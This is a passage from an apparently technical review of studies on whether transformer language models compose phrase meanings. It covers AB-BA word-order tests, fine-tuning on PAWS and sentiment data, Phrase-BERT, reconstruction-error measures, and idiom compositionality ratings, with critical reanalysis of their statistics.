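PAWS training slightly lowered the correlations at many layers, for most models and kinds of phrase vector. Three of the highest scores rose, but the changes for BERT and DistilBERT are too small to mean much with 410 pairs. Only XLM-RoBERTa clearly gained, and it started near zero.

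All five models learned the PAWS task, with accuracies from 80.1% for BERT to 91.2% for XLM-RoBERTa. These figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 677 pairs to decide when to stop training. RoBERTa had the second-highest accuracy, 90.8%, but its performance on the AB-BA pairs fell the most. High accuracy on PAWS is therefore weak evidence that a model's phrase vectors have improved.

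Sentiment training helped more. The paper and the text of the dissertation both put BERT's best correlation at about 0.39 instead of 0.359, but by either figure it rose a lot. Yu and Ettinger describe the benefits as small and localized. That seems to understate BERT's gain a little, since its shortfall from the expected value shrank from about 0.18 to 0.09 even though its correlation on all of BiRD also rose, from 0.565 to 0.640. XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa improved too but are still far below what their full-dataset scores would predict.

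RoBERTa got worse on the AB-BA pairs after either kind of training. On the full dataset, sentiment training left its highest correlation almost unchanged, at 0.556, and improved the results from its later layers. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning helped RoBERTa retain word content through its layers but weakened what little information it had about composition.

The results differ for the classifier that looks for paraphrases among pairs with 50% word overlap. After sentiment training, RoBERTa's best accuracy rose from 60.1% to 63.9% and XLM-RoBERTa's from 58.3% to 64.1%, but BERT's rose by only 0.4 points. All five models ended up between 63.6% and 64.8%. It's suspicious that such different models finished so close together, and the test itself may limit their accuracy. If so, it can't show much improvement however the vectors change.

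Putting the phrases into sentences didn't change the overall result. Sentiment training still helped more than PAWS training, which surprised Yu because PAWS consists of whole sentences.

### The peak in BERT's fourth layer

BERT improved most at the CLS token, whose correlation on the AB-BA pairs jumped at the fourth layer. To find out why, Yu and Ettinger split the sentiment phrases by length and fine-tuned BERT separately on each length from two to six words. Each group had about 10,000 to 15,000 phrases.

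The fourth-layer peak appeared in some form at every phrase length. It was strongest for two-word phrases and weakest for six-word phrases, and group size doesn't explain this order. A peak at one layer could easily be an accident of picking the best of 65 combinations of layer and vector. The peak appeared in several training runs, which makes an accident less likely, but the runs aren't fully independent because they all started from the same BERT and used the same 410 test pairs.

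Training on all phrase lengths together gave the highest peak. The researchers take this as a sign that varied lengths encourage attention to composition. However, the advantage may come from having more data, because the full dataset is more than 14 times as large as any of the groups, and they didn't test a mixed set the size of one group.

It's not obvious why sentiment labels should help with "law school" and "school law", since neither phrase is particularly positive or negative. The model may have learned something general about how words modify each other, or it may have adapted to short inputs. BERT's pre-training used long stretches of text, and fine-tuning on phrases may have trained the CLS token to summarise two or three words, whatever the labels were. This second explanation would fit the result that two-word phrases worked best. Fine-tuning BERT on the same phrases with randomly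 shuffled labels would test it. If the fourth-layer peak appeared again, it would have little to do with learning how meanings combine.

Sentiment training changed BERT's vectors much more than PAWS training did. Yu and Ettinger compared the vectors for the same phrases before and after fine-tuning, using cosine similarity. After sentiment training, the CLS vector stayed close to the original until the fifth layer and then diverged quickly. Yu and Ettinger suggest that the fourth layer combines information retained from pre-training with a new sensitivity to phrases, but they did not test this.

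### Does swap distance explain the PAWS result?

Yu and Ettinger suspected that a model could solve PAWS-QQP by a shortcut, without representing what the sentences mean. The shortcut is the distance that a swapped word moves, relative to the length of the sentence:

d = |i − j| / max(l₁, l₂)

Here i and j are the positions of the first swapped word in the two sentences, and l₁ and l₂ are the sentences' lengths in words. In the six-word question "Can a bad person become good?", "bad" moves from third to sixth place, so d = 3/6 = 0.5.

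Among the 677 evaluation pairs, paraphrases tended to have smaller distances than non-paraphrases, and the fine-tuned models' answers followed a similar pattern. A linear classifier trained on the distance alone was right 71.34% of the time. The researchers call this comparable to the transformers' performance and conclude that PAWS training may push models towards low-level information that has little to do with meaning.

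However, always answering "no" would do about equally well. Zhang and colleagues report that 31.3% of all 12,665 PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so "no" is right for 68.7% of them. They don't give the share for the 677 evaluation pairs alone, but if those resemble a random sample of the whole, about 65% to 72% should be non-paraphrases, a range that includes 71.34%.

The bag-of-words model allows a closer estimate. Two sentences made of the same words look almost identical to it, so it should answer "yes" nearly every time, and its accuracy should then roughly equal the share of paraphrases. When trained on ordinary Quora questions, it scored 29.0% on the 677 pairs. That suggests that always answering "no" would score about 71%, practically the same as the classifier. (The model also used pairs of neighbouring words, so the estimate is approximate.)

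The 71.34% accuracy is therefore not evidence that swap distance is enough to solve the task. Distance and meaning may still be linked, as the researchers' plot suggests, but this accuracy doesn't measure the strength of that link. They could measure it by using equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, or by reporting accuracy separately for each, as Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych did for PAWS-QQP in *Mind the Trade-off* (2020). With separate reporting, a classifier that always answers "no" would score 100% on non-paraphrases and 0% on paraphrases.

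The fine-tuned transformers scored 9 to 20 points more than the distance classifier, so they must have used more than distance. Other evidence makes a simple shortcut less likely. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on PAWS-QQP and on HANS, a set of inference questions generated from a few templates. The models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS-QQP even with all the training pairs. They also did worse on PAWS-QQP when the sentences were longer or had more complex grammar. The models may still have made some use of swap distance, but they would probably have learned faster if they had relied mainly on an easy clue.

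Training on PAWS also helps somewhat with text from other sources. Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN, an older network that compares two sentences word by word, on Quora questions and tested it on PAWS pairs made from Wikipedia. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, where random answers would get about 44%. Adding the Quora PAWS pairs to the training data raised the score from 46.0% to 70.5%, compared with 92.9% after training on Wikipedia pairs. The same swapping program had produced many of the pairs in both sets, so some of the gain could come from a shortcut that works on both.

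If the models did learn something about word order and meaning from PAWS, the form of the task may explain why their phrase vectors didn't improve. BERT normally receives both sentences as a single input, as Utama and colleagues describe, so its attention can compare them word by word. It never has to store the meaning of each sentence in a separate vector. The AB-BA test instead gives the model one phrase at a time and compares the resulting vectors. A model could therefore become very good at PAWS without improving on the AB-BA test.

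This would also explain why PAWS training hardly changed BERT's phrase vectors. Yu and Ettinger see that as another sign that the task is trivial, but it could equally mean that the model learned to compare sentences rather than to represent them. The small size of the dataset may have contributed too. A better experiment would train the model to judge each pair using only two vectors, one computed separately for each sentence. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an older recurrent network that worked this way reached 57.6% on PAWS-QQP after training on it, against BERT's 85.0%. The recurrent network had no pre-training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of separate vectors, but it suggests that this version of the task is hard.

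### Phrase-BERT

Wang, Thompson and Iyyer (2021), in *Phrase-BERT*, trained BERT specifically to produce phrase vectors. They average the token vectors from the last layer and use contrastive training, which moves the vectors of matching texts together and those of non-matching texts apart. For a phrase with vector p, a matching text with vector p⁺ and a non-matching text with vector p⁻, training tries to reduce

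J = max(0, 1 − |p − p⁻| + |p − p⁺|).

If the matching text is at distance 1.5 from the phrase and the non-matching text is at distance 1.8, then J = 1 − 1.8 + 1.5 = 0.7. J reaches zero only when the non-matching text is at least 1 further from the phrase than the matching text.

The training used two sets of examples. For the first, the researchers took 100,000 phrases from Wikipedia and had a GPT-2 model paraphrase them without reusing any of their content words. "Complete control", for instance, became "full power of the system". To get a non-matching phrase, they replaced one content word at random before paraphrasing, so "complete control" might become "fluid control" and then "no change to the water level". Neither paraphrase shares a content word with the original, so a model can't use word overlap to tell which one matches.

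The second set pairs phrases with 120-token passages from books. The matching passage is one in which the phrase occurred, with the phrase hidden, and the non-matching passage is chosen at random.

Neither set teaches the model that word order matters. A sum of word vectors could rank "full power of the system" above "no change to the water level", because "full" and "power" are closer in meaning to "complete" and "control" than "water" and "level" are. The training never contrasts a phrase with a reordered version of itself, so there is no particular reason to expect the model to learn to separate "law school" from "school law".

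Wang and colleagues tested the result on Turney's multiple-choice questions, on all of BiRD, and on two datasets designed to prevent models from relying on word overlap. PPDB-filtered has 19,416 pairs of short phrases and uses Yu and Ettinger's control for word overlap, in which each shared word occurs in both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. For example, "world affairs" is paired with "global affairs" as a paraphrase and with "domestic affairs" as a non-paraphrase. PAWS-short has 1,300 of the shortest PAWS examples, about nine tokens long on average, with equal numbers of paraphrases and non-paraphrases.

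The table shows correlations for BiRD and accuracy in percent for the rest. Sentence-BERT is a version of BERT trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings.

| Model | Turney | BiRD | PPDB-filtered | PAWS-short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.6 | 0.444 | 60.1 | 50.0 |
| Sentence-BERT | 51.8 | 0.687 | 64.2 | 50.0 |
| Phrase-BERT, paraphrases only | 55.4 | 0.682 | 68.0 | 50.0 |
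| Phrase-BERT, passages only | 55.0 | 0.672 | 65.0 | 49.2 |
| Phrase-BERT, both | 57.2 | 0.688 | 68.0 | 58.9 |

Phrase-BERT does much better than BERT on BiRD, but it only matches Sentence-BERT, which had no special training on phrases. The comparison also understates BERT's performance because it uses the last layer, which is a poor source of phrase vectors. BERT's best layer reaches 0.565 on the same data. The main paper reports no separate score for the AB-BA pairs, which would be the best test of whether the improvement goes beyond word content.

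Phrase-BERT leads Sentence-BERT by almost four points on PPDB-filtered. The difference is probably real, but the test resembles Phrase-BERT's training. Both involve judging whether two short phrases are paraphrases when word overlap gives no clue, and in both, comparing individual words can help. The phrases come from different sources, so Phrase-BERT hasn't simply memorised the answers. But it may lead because it's better at matching related words, not because it composes their meanings.

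PAWS-short is the more interesting result because its sentences resemble the training data less and word order matters more. Phrase-BERT scored 58.9%, and no other model scored above 50.1%. A classifier that gives every pair the same answer scores 50% on balanced data, so most of the classifiers had probably learned nothing. Each had hundreds of thousands of weights and at most 1,300 examples, so failure is unsurprising even if the vectors contained useful information. The small dataset also makes Phrase-BERT's score uncertain. The margin of error would be almost three points if all 1,300 pairs were used for testing, and about seven points if only 200 were.

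Wang and colleagues attribute the PAWS-short result partly to training on book passages, which are longer than the phrases and so prepare the model for longer inputs. But the version trained only on passages scored 49.2%. It is unclear why the two kinds of training would help together when neither helps alone, and the experiment is worth repeating before relying on the result.

Some of the baselines look doubtful as well. A classifier trained on averaged GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors, scored 47.2% on the ordinary PPDB pairs. The non-paraphrases in that set are random, so word overlap should be a very helpful clue. A score below chance on such an easy task probably means there was an error somewhere.

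The researchers also compared which phrases each model places closest to a given phrase. For BERT, the neighbours of "pulls the trigger" include "pulled the trigger" and "squeezed the trigger". For Phrase-BERT, they include "picks up his gun" and "takes aim". Phrase-BERT depends less on shared words here, which Wang and colleagues see as a sign that composition plays a larger role. However, people can take aim without pulling the trigger, so BERT's neighbours are arguably closer in meaning. A model that merely groups phrases by topic would also produce neighbours like Phrase-BERT's.

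### What better training data would need

In the dissertation, Yu proposes training on phrases whose labels cover more of their meaning than sentiment does, after removing clues that would let a model guess the labels. Yu didn't test this. The proposal is sensible, but richer labels may not be enough if few of the phrases require the model to attend to word order.

Tu and colleagues' results support this concern. They found that pre-trained models can learn from a small minority of examples that contradict a misleading pattern, but don't extend this to patterns missing from the training data. In a large set of inference questions, one sentence follows from the other in most pairs with high word overlap. The researchers removed counterexamples to this pattern, starting with those with the highest overlap. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored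 close to chance on HANS. Paraphrase questions seem to need more counterexamples than inference questions. Only 247 of the roughly 364,000 pairs in the ordinary Quora training set are non-paraphrases with exactly the same words, and BERT scored 36.1% on PAWS-QQP even after long training on that set.

For two-word phrases, the obvious counterexamples are AB-BA pairs that differ in meaning. Asaadi and colleagues left more than 3,600 AB-BA pairs they found in Wikipedia unrated, so someone could still rate these for training and keep the 410 pairs in BiRD as the test. The training pairs would need to share as few words as possible with the test pairs, or a model could improve by learning facts about "law" and "school" instead of how nouns combine.

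Work on sentences suggests that even this might not fully repair the weakness. Ralev and colleagues' embedding models got worse at search after training on swapped roles, and in Fodor and colleagues' experiments, further training helped SentBERT mainly on the kinds of sentence pairs in its training data. A gain on AB-BA pairs would therefore be more convincing if the model also improved on a construction absent from its training data, such as verbs with their objects, and did no worse at its ordinary tasks.

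## Predicting a phrase's vector from the vectors of its words

The AB-BA test requires human ratings, and BiRD has them for only 410 AB-BA pairs. Reconstruction error measures how well a function predicts a phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. It can be computed without ratings for any phrase that can be split in two, so a test can cover hundreds of thousands of phrases.

Let u and v be the vectors of the two parts, w the vector of the whole phrase, f the function, and δ a distance, usually one minus the cosine. The reconstruction error over n phrases is

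E = (1/n) Σᵢ δ(wᵢ, f(uᵢ, vᵢ)).

For example, if u = (3, 1) and v = (1, 2), addition predicts (4, 3). If the model's vector for the phrase is (5, 0), the cosine is 20/25 = 0.8 and the error is 0.2.

Andreas (2019) introduced this measure in a slightly different form in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. In that version, the tester searches for the part vectors u and v that minimize the error, so a small error only means that some set of part vectors would explain the phrase vectors. The studies of phrases and compounds below are stricter because they take u and v from the model itself.

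Like the general principle of compositionality, the test is uninformative if f can be any function, as Andreas also shows. The tester must therefore choose a narrow class of functions in advance, and the score depends on that choice.

A low prediction error can even be a bad sign. Andreas trained 100 pairs of small networks on a game in which one network describes objects in a code and the other has to reconstruct them. Pairs whose codes had a lower prediction error tended to do worse at the game, largely because many of these codes were trivial. A network that sends the same message whatever it observes has a perfectly predictable code. Similarly, a language model that gave every phrase the same vector would have an error of zero.

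### Candidate functions

Researchers have mostly tried these functions:

| Function | Predicted phrase vector |
|---|---|
| Addition | u + v |
| Weighted addition | αu + βv |
| Multiplication | u and v multiplied entry by entry |
| Dilation | (u · u)v + (λ − 1)(u · v)u |
| Linear regression | Pu + Qv + k |
| Small neural network | a nonlinear function of u and v |

Here α, β and λ are single numbers, P and Q are matrices, and k is a constant vector, all fitted to the data. An affine function is weighted addition plus a constant vector.

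Dilation stretches v by a factor of λ along the direction of u. For "law school", it amplifies what the vector for "school" already shares with the vector for "law". If the vectors have length 1, dilation is equivalent to weighted addition with a weight on u that grows with the cosine between the two vectors.

Linear regression in effect gives each word one vector for first position (Pu) and another for second (Qv), then adds the two that match the word order. It can therefore give "law school" and "school law" different vectors. But "law" contributes the same vector to "law school" as to "law firm", although a law school teaches law and a law firm practises it. For one word's contribution to depend on the other word, the function must multiply the two vectors in some way or be nonlinear like the neural network.

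### Phrases from parsed text

Liu and Neubig took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts annotated with grammatical structure, and used the annotations to split each phrase in two. They took vectors from the last layer of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. For each model they tried both the CLS token's vector (the last token's for GPT-2) and the average of all the token vectors.

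An affine function fit best in most cases. For BERT's CLS token, the weight was 12 on the left part and 20 on the right part, so the prediction for "green eggs and ham" is 12 times the vector for "green eggs", plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus a constant vector.

The average cosine between predicted and actual vectors was 0.932 for BERT's CLS token and 0.9995 for RoBERTa's. Anisotropy inflates these figures. For RoBERTa, simply using the vector of the left part as the prediction gave 0.9985. Liu and Neubig therefore divided by the error on random phrases:

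error ratio = (mean distance from prediction to actual vector) / (mean distance from prediction to a random phrase's vector)

A ratio of 1 means that predictions are no closer to the right phrases than to random ones. For BERT's CLS token, the affine function's mean distance was 0.068 and its ratio was 0.39. The mean distance to random phrases must therefore have been about 0.17, so even a random phrase had an average cosine of about 0.83 with the prediction.

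The correction can change which function looks best. For DeBERTa's CLS token, the affine function had the highest raw cosine of all the functions tested, 0.9997, but also the worst error ratio, 0.94. The next table gives the ratios for four other sets of vectors, where lower is better:

| Prediction | BERT, CLS | BERT, average | RoBERTa, average | GPT-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left part alone | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
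| Right part alone | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Sum of both | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Affine function | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Small network | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The right part alone does nearly as well as the affine function, and for BERT's CLS token there is no real difference. So the good fit is weak evidence that the models combine two parts. The right part probably does so well because of how English phrases divide. The most common type in the data is a preposition followed by a noun phrase, as in "in / the marketplace", and phrases like "the / way" and "to / be the enemy" are also common. In such phrases the right part contains most or all of the content. This could also explain why the right part gets more weight, in which case the ratio of 12 to 20 reflects the choice of phrases as much as anything BERT does.

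Averaged vectors have another problem. Suppose that the left part has m tokens and the right part n, and that no token's vector changes when the parts come together. Ignoring the special tokens, the average for the whole phrase is then

w = (m·u + n·v) / (m + n),

which is a weighted sum of the parts by definition. The error for averaged vectors therefore measures how much the tokens influence one another, plus the effect of using the same weights for phrases of all lengths. A model in which words had no effect on each other would score very well, though it would not be composing anything.

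Predictability also varied with the type of phrase. Averaged vectors were less predictable for names made of two proper nouns, as they should be, since a name's parts often reveal little about what it refers to. But CLS vectors were less predictable for phrases like "the way", whose meaning is highly compositional. With averaged vectors, longer phrases were much more predictable (the rank correlation between length and predictability was 0.71 for BERT), while CLS vectors showed no consistent trend.

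### Compounds in newer embedding models

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, applied all six functions to embedding models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI, and to BERT. Their main dataset has 8,956 English compounds written as one word, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog". They also recombined the parts to make 10,000 new compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut".

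They scored each function in two ways. One is the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors. The other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the distribution of these cosines, P, differs from the distribution of cosines between 1,000 random pairs of compounds, Q. With M as the average of P and Q, it is

D = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

The value is zero if the two distributions are the same, and reaches its maximum if they don't overlap at all. These are the results for addition and regression:

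| Model | Addition, cosine | Addition, divergence | Regression, cosine | Regression, divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.824 | 0.922 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.819 | 0.767 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.289 | 0.932 | 0.501 |

Weighted addition and dilation did almost exactly as well as plain addition. Multiplication failed, with cosines near zero for the three embedding models and −0.61 for BERT.

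Nagar and colleagues find it striking that addition comes so close to regression. The two have nearly equal divergences, but this may only be because the measure has reached its maximum. Some standard software returns the square root of the divergence by default, calculated with natural logarithms, and this value cannot exceed √(ln 2) ≈ 0.8326. The highest divergence in the paper is 0.832, almost exactly that limit. If the researchers reported this square root, addition already separates the two distributions almost completely, and even a better function could not score much higher.

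The gap is larger in the cosines, which average 0.772 for addition and 0.868 for regression across the three embedding models. Regression therefore closes about 40% of the distance between addition's average and a perfect cosine of 1. Some of that gain could come from overfitting, because the paper mentions a separate test set only for the neural network. The OpenAI vectors have 3,072 entries each, so the regression has 6,144 inputs for at most 8,956 compounds.

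Addition also worked well on 625 simple phrases such as "red ball" and "metal papaya". With Google's and Mistral's embedding models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was nearly as close to "red ball" as "red-colored ball" was, and closer than "ball is red-colored". This result supports addition but also suggests a weakness in the embedding models, because "ball is red-colored" means almost the same as "red ball" and has some grammatical structure, while the sum contains only the two words.

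### Why BERT's cosine of 0.891 is misleading

BERT is the most compositional of the four models under addition when judged by cosine, and OpenAI's model is by far the least. But BERT is the least compositional when judged by the divergence, scoring 0.289 while the others score about 0.82, because random pairs of compounds also have high cosines in BERT.

Simple arithmetic shows how little 0.891 can mean. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that any two of them have a cosine of c, whatever they stand for. The cosine between the sum of two vectors and a third is then

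cos(u + v, w) = 2c / √(2 + 2c).

With c = 0.86, this comes to 0.89. BERT could therefore get its score even if the vectors of "book" and "store" were no closer to the vector of "bookstore" than to that of "toothache".

The same arithmetic shows a weakness in Nagar and colleagues' baseline, which is the cosine between random pairs of actual compounds. In this example the baseline would be 0.86, but a sum of two unrelated vectors scores 0.89, so it would seem to do better than chance. This effect may explain part of even BERT's small divergence. Liu and Neubig's control is better because it compares the prediction itself with a random phrase.

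But BERT's poor result doesn't show that its architecture is worse at composition. The researchers took BERT's vector from the CLS token in the last layer, which Yu and Ettinger advise against using as a phrase vector. The other three models, unlike BERT, were trained to produce one vector for a whole text. The comparison therefore reflects this difference in training as much as the difference between old and new designs. It should at least have included BERT's averaged token vectors and an embedding model built on BERT.

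Guo and colleagues tested a model of that second kind. They used 2,458 sentences, each labelled with the concepts it mentions. For example, the labels for "Can you find me an Adventure movie playing at AMC NewPark in Newark?" are location, theater name and genre. For each of the 90 combinations of labels, they averaged the vectors of all the sentences that had it. They then left out one combination at a time, fitted a vector for each label using the other combinations' averages, and added the vectors for the left-out combination's labels to predict its average. As a baseline, they repeated this with shuffled labels.

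| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Right combination among the five nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% |

SBERT here is a small Sentence-BERT model, and addition works as well for it as for OpenAI's model. Nagar and colleagues suggest that BERT does badly partly because its tokens attend to words on both sides. SBERT's tokens do too, so this can't be much of an obstacle. (Llama 2 again has the highest cosine and the lowest success rate.)

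Addition worked less well for word2vec, a set of fixed word vectors. Guo and colleagues predicted the vectors of words like "weightily" by adding vectors for the root and the suffixes. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was only 0.44, though this was better than with shuffled data.

### Architecture or training?

Nagar and colleagues conclude that compositionality comes from the architecture of embedding models, not their training, because addition predicts the vectors of invented compounds as well as those of real ones. With Mistral's model, the average cosine was 0.862 for invented compounds and 0.854 for real ones.

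This shows that a model need not have seen a compound before to handle it. But training on many ordinary compounds could also teach a model to handle new ones in the same way, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Testing the claim would have required running the same architecture with random weights, which the study didn't include. The paper's appendix also lists BERT's training task, smaller training set and smaller size as possible reasons for its low score.

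Guo and colleagues included an untrained BERT as the first of a series of snapshots taken during training. Its cosine was almost identical with real labels (0.9884) and shuffled ones (0.9882). Yet the right combination was among the five nearest 44% of the time with real labels, compared with 4% with shuffled ones. After two million training steps, the figure for real labels was 48%.

So an untrained network can already pass part of the test. Its word vectors are random and carry no information about meaning, but the same word gets the same starting vector every time. Sentences with the same labels probably share many words, and a trace of those words is enough to identify the combination. Nagar and colleagues may therefore be partly right about architecture, but the architecture on its own provides information about which words a sentence contains. The results from SBERT's layers support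 this reading. The success rate was already 59% before the first attention layer, the same as in the last layer, and it peaked at 66% in between.

Training clearly matters too. After 20,000 steps, BERT's cosine with the real labels was 0.88, well above the 0.77 for shuffled ones.

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, found large differences between models with similar architectures in how word pieces combine into words. They used 3,432 English words that six language models store both whole and in two pieces, such as "limit" and "li" + "mit". They fed the pieces to each model separately and combined the two vectors by addition, multiplication or absolute difference. They then fitted a rotation that brings the combined vectors as close as possible to the whole-word vectors. For words not used in the fitting, they counted how often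 the nearest whole word was the right one.

Addition gave the best match in every model. In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the match was good in all layers. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, it was good in the early layers and got worse in the later ones. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it was only moderate at the input and disappeared almost immediately. When the Llama models received both pieces together, the match became good in the middle layers, so they seem to combine the pieces only when they can process them in context.

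The versions of these models without instruction training showed the same three patterns, so the differences must arise in pre-training. Peng and colleagues suspect that the mix of training data causes them, but the developers haven't disclosed enough about the data to check. This is another reason to doubt that architecture alone explains such scores.

It's not clear that adding the vectors of word pieces has much to do with meaning. Addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for roots like "limit", which fits the idea that it captures some composition. But it also worked to some extent for the roots, even though "li" and "mit" don't combine to give the meaning of "limit". The vectors may match partly because they encode spelling. Peng and colleagues found that the vectors contain information about word length, especially in the early layers.

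### Pooling tokens inside the model

A close match between two vectors doesn't show that the model could use the predicted vector in place of the real ones. In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) test this directly with a method called constituent-aware pooling. At a chosen layer, they replace the vectors of all the tokens in a word or phrase with a single vector, such as their average or sum, and the remaining layers process the shorter sequence. They argue that if the model has already combined the tokens into a stable unit, this should barely reduce its performance.

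They tested eight models with up to 8 billion parameters on three tasks, which were to name the word that fits a definition, give a synonym, and give a broader term. They counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly before the intervention. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four models lost on the definition task when the researchers averaged the pieces of each word:

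| Depth of the layer | GPT-2 large | Qwen 3B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 12.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 |
| 25% | 4.9 | 8.6 | 5.9 | 16.2 |
| 75% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 31.0 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 10.6 |

Keeping only the last token's vector was far worse for some models. Llama 3 8B lost 95 points at a quarter of its depth and 60 points at three quarters. The earlier tokens evidently hold information that the model still uses, so the last token's vector may be a poor choice of phrase vector.

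Pooling whole phrases hurt performance more than pooling words, especially on the synonym and broader-term tasks. But the prompts for these tasks are very short, such as "happy is a synonym of". Pooling phrases may merge the words that specify the task, so the model could fail even if it processes the meaning of "happy" correctly.

Any pooled vector might impair the model's performance, since none occurred in training. To test this, Aljaafari and colleagues also pooled random groups of tokens. When they pooled at a quarter of the model's depth, Llama 3 3B's accuracy was 68.9% with real words and 39.0% with random groups, so it matters which tokens are pooled together. They ran this control only for words and only on the definition task, not for phrases, where it would give the most useful evidence about composition.

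The researchers conclude that models compose meaning across many layers rather than at any particular one. They suggest that training to predict the next token rewards a model for keeping tokens distinct and combining them late. This is plausible, but the damage from pooling is only indirect evidence for it. A model could represent the meaning of "law school" well at one token and still need the separate vectors for other purposes, such as tracking word order.

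The small losses in late layers are also hard to interpret. These models predict the next word from the vector at the last position, so by the final layer the vectors at earlier positions no longer affect the answer. Pooling them there would be harmless whether or not the model had composed the phrase's meaning.

### Why a high score is compatible with failing the AB-BA test

A model whose phrase vectors were exact sums would fail the AB-BA test, and unequal weights, like the 12 and 20 for BERT, would help little. A model with a high but imperfect score could pass or fail. If the vectors of "law school" and "school law" each have a cosine of p with the sum of their word vectors, the cosine between the two phrases can be anything from 2p² − 1 to 1. For p = 0.852, the average for Google's model on compounds, the range is 0.45 to 1. Within that range, a model could rank AB-BA pairs exactly as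 people do, in the opposite order or at random, with the same reconstruction error.

What matters for the AB-BA test is the residual, the part of the phrase vector that the prediction misses:

r = w − f(u, v)

If the phrase vector represents the fact that a law school teaches law, most of that information has to be in the residual when f is a simple sum. Reconstruction error counts the residual as a failure of composition, but a model needs the residual to do well on AB-BA pairs. BERT's phrase vectors are fairly predictable from their parts but do badly on AB-BA pairs, and these two results therefore don't contradict each other.

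None of these studies compared phrases with their reversed versions, but the two methods would be easy to combine. A tester could fit a function to other phrases by least squares, use it to predict the vectors of the phrases in BiRD's 410 AB-BA pairs, and subtract the predictions from the actual vectors. This would remove much of the word content that the two phrases in a pair share. The tester could then correlate the cosines between the paired residuals with the human ratings. A clear positive correlation would be evidence that the model adds something for the particular combination of words, even if cosines between the original vectors are too crude to detect it.

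## Idioms and compounds whose meaning is not the sum of their parts

If a model represents phrases as people understand them, the vector for a compositional phrase like "population growth" should be predictable from the vectors of its parts. This should be much less true of an idiom like "gravy train", which means an easy way of making money. Testing this requires human ratings of how compositional each phrase is.

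### Rating how compositional a phrase is

Liu and Neubig asked people to rate, from 1 to 3, how well they could understand a phrase by combining the usual meanings of its two parts. The instructions gave "ivory tower" as an example of a 1, because nobody could work out from the words that it means being out of touch with ordinary people. "Balance sheet" was a 2, since the connection is clear only to someone who already knows the meaning, and "brown dog" was a 3. If a phrase also had a literal meaning, raters had to judge the idiomatic one.

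*Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (He, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses a finer scale, from 0 for idiomatic to 5 for fully compositional. Its dataset has 280 English and 180 Portuguese noun compounds. Each appears in three sentences from real texts, and about ten people rated each sentence. In English, idiomatic compounds like "gravy train" averaged 0.95, partly compositional ones like "grandfather clock", which is a clock but not a grandfather, averaged 2.34, and compositional ones like "research project" averaged 4.13.

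Liu and Neubig point out that in earlier datasets of two-word phrases, people tended to rate more frequent phrases as more compositional. A model's scores could then agree with the ratings just because both depend on how common a phrase is, which would make the ratings a misleading test.

### Idioms matched with ordinary phrases

To remove this clue, Liu and Neubig built a dataset called CHIP. They collected idioms from earlier studies and, for each one, searched a database of phrases from English books for three other phrases with the same grammatical structure and nearly the same frequency. For example, they matched "school of hard knocks" with "field of social studies" and "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". Three graduate students rated 1,001 phrases. The correlation between the ratings and frequency was only 0.008, which shows that the matching worked.

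The raters' agreement was 0.66 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The researchers had chosen the raters from six candidates partly because they agreed well, so other people might agree less. Still, if 0.66 is roughly the reliability of one rater, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of about 0.85, and a perfect model could reach a correlation of about 0.92 with that average.

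No model came close to that. Liu and Neubig scored each phrase by how well its parts predicted its vector. The highest rank correlation between these scores and the ratings was 0.19, for RoBERTa's CLS token. For averaged token vectors, the correlation was 0.14 in RoBERTa, 0.13 in BERT, and slightly negative in DeBERTa and GPT-2. The 0.19 is too high to be chance, but it accounts for less than 4% of the variance in the rankings.

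Correcting for phrase length would make little difference to the match between the models' scores and the human ratings, even though the models' scores tended to rise with the number of words and the human ratings hardly did. For RoBERTa's averaged vectors, the reported correlations imply a change from 0.14 to about 0.13.

The raters also judged how much each part of a phrase contributes to its meaning. Liu and Neubig then checked whether the phrase's vector was closer to the part that people considered more important. The models were right between 44% and 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. These percentages fit a test of 342 phrases, in which chance alone could easily produce anything from 45% to 55%. (The paper's formula appears to have its inequality the wrong way round. If the researchers really computed it like that, the correct range would be 47% to 56%, which is no better.)

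In a typical error, RoBERTa's vector for "noble gas" was closer to its vector for "noble" than to the one for "gas". People rated the phrase as closer to "gas", because a noble gas is a kind of gas. RoBERTa made similar mistakes with "grandfather clock" and "ballpark estimate". In all three phrases, the first word has an unusual or figurative sense and the second names the kind of thing the phrase refers to. A phrase vector that retains the first word's usual sense will therefore be too close to that word's vector.

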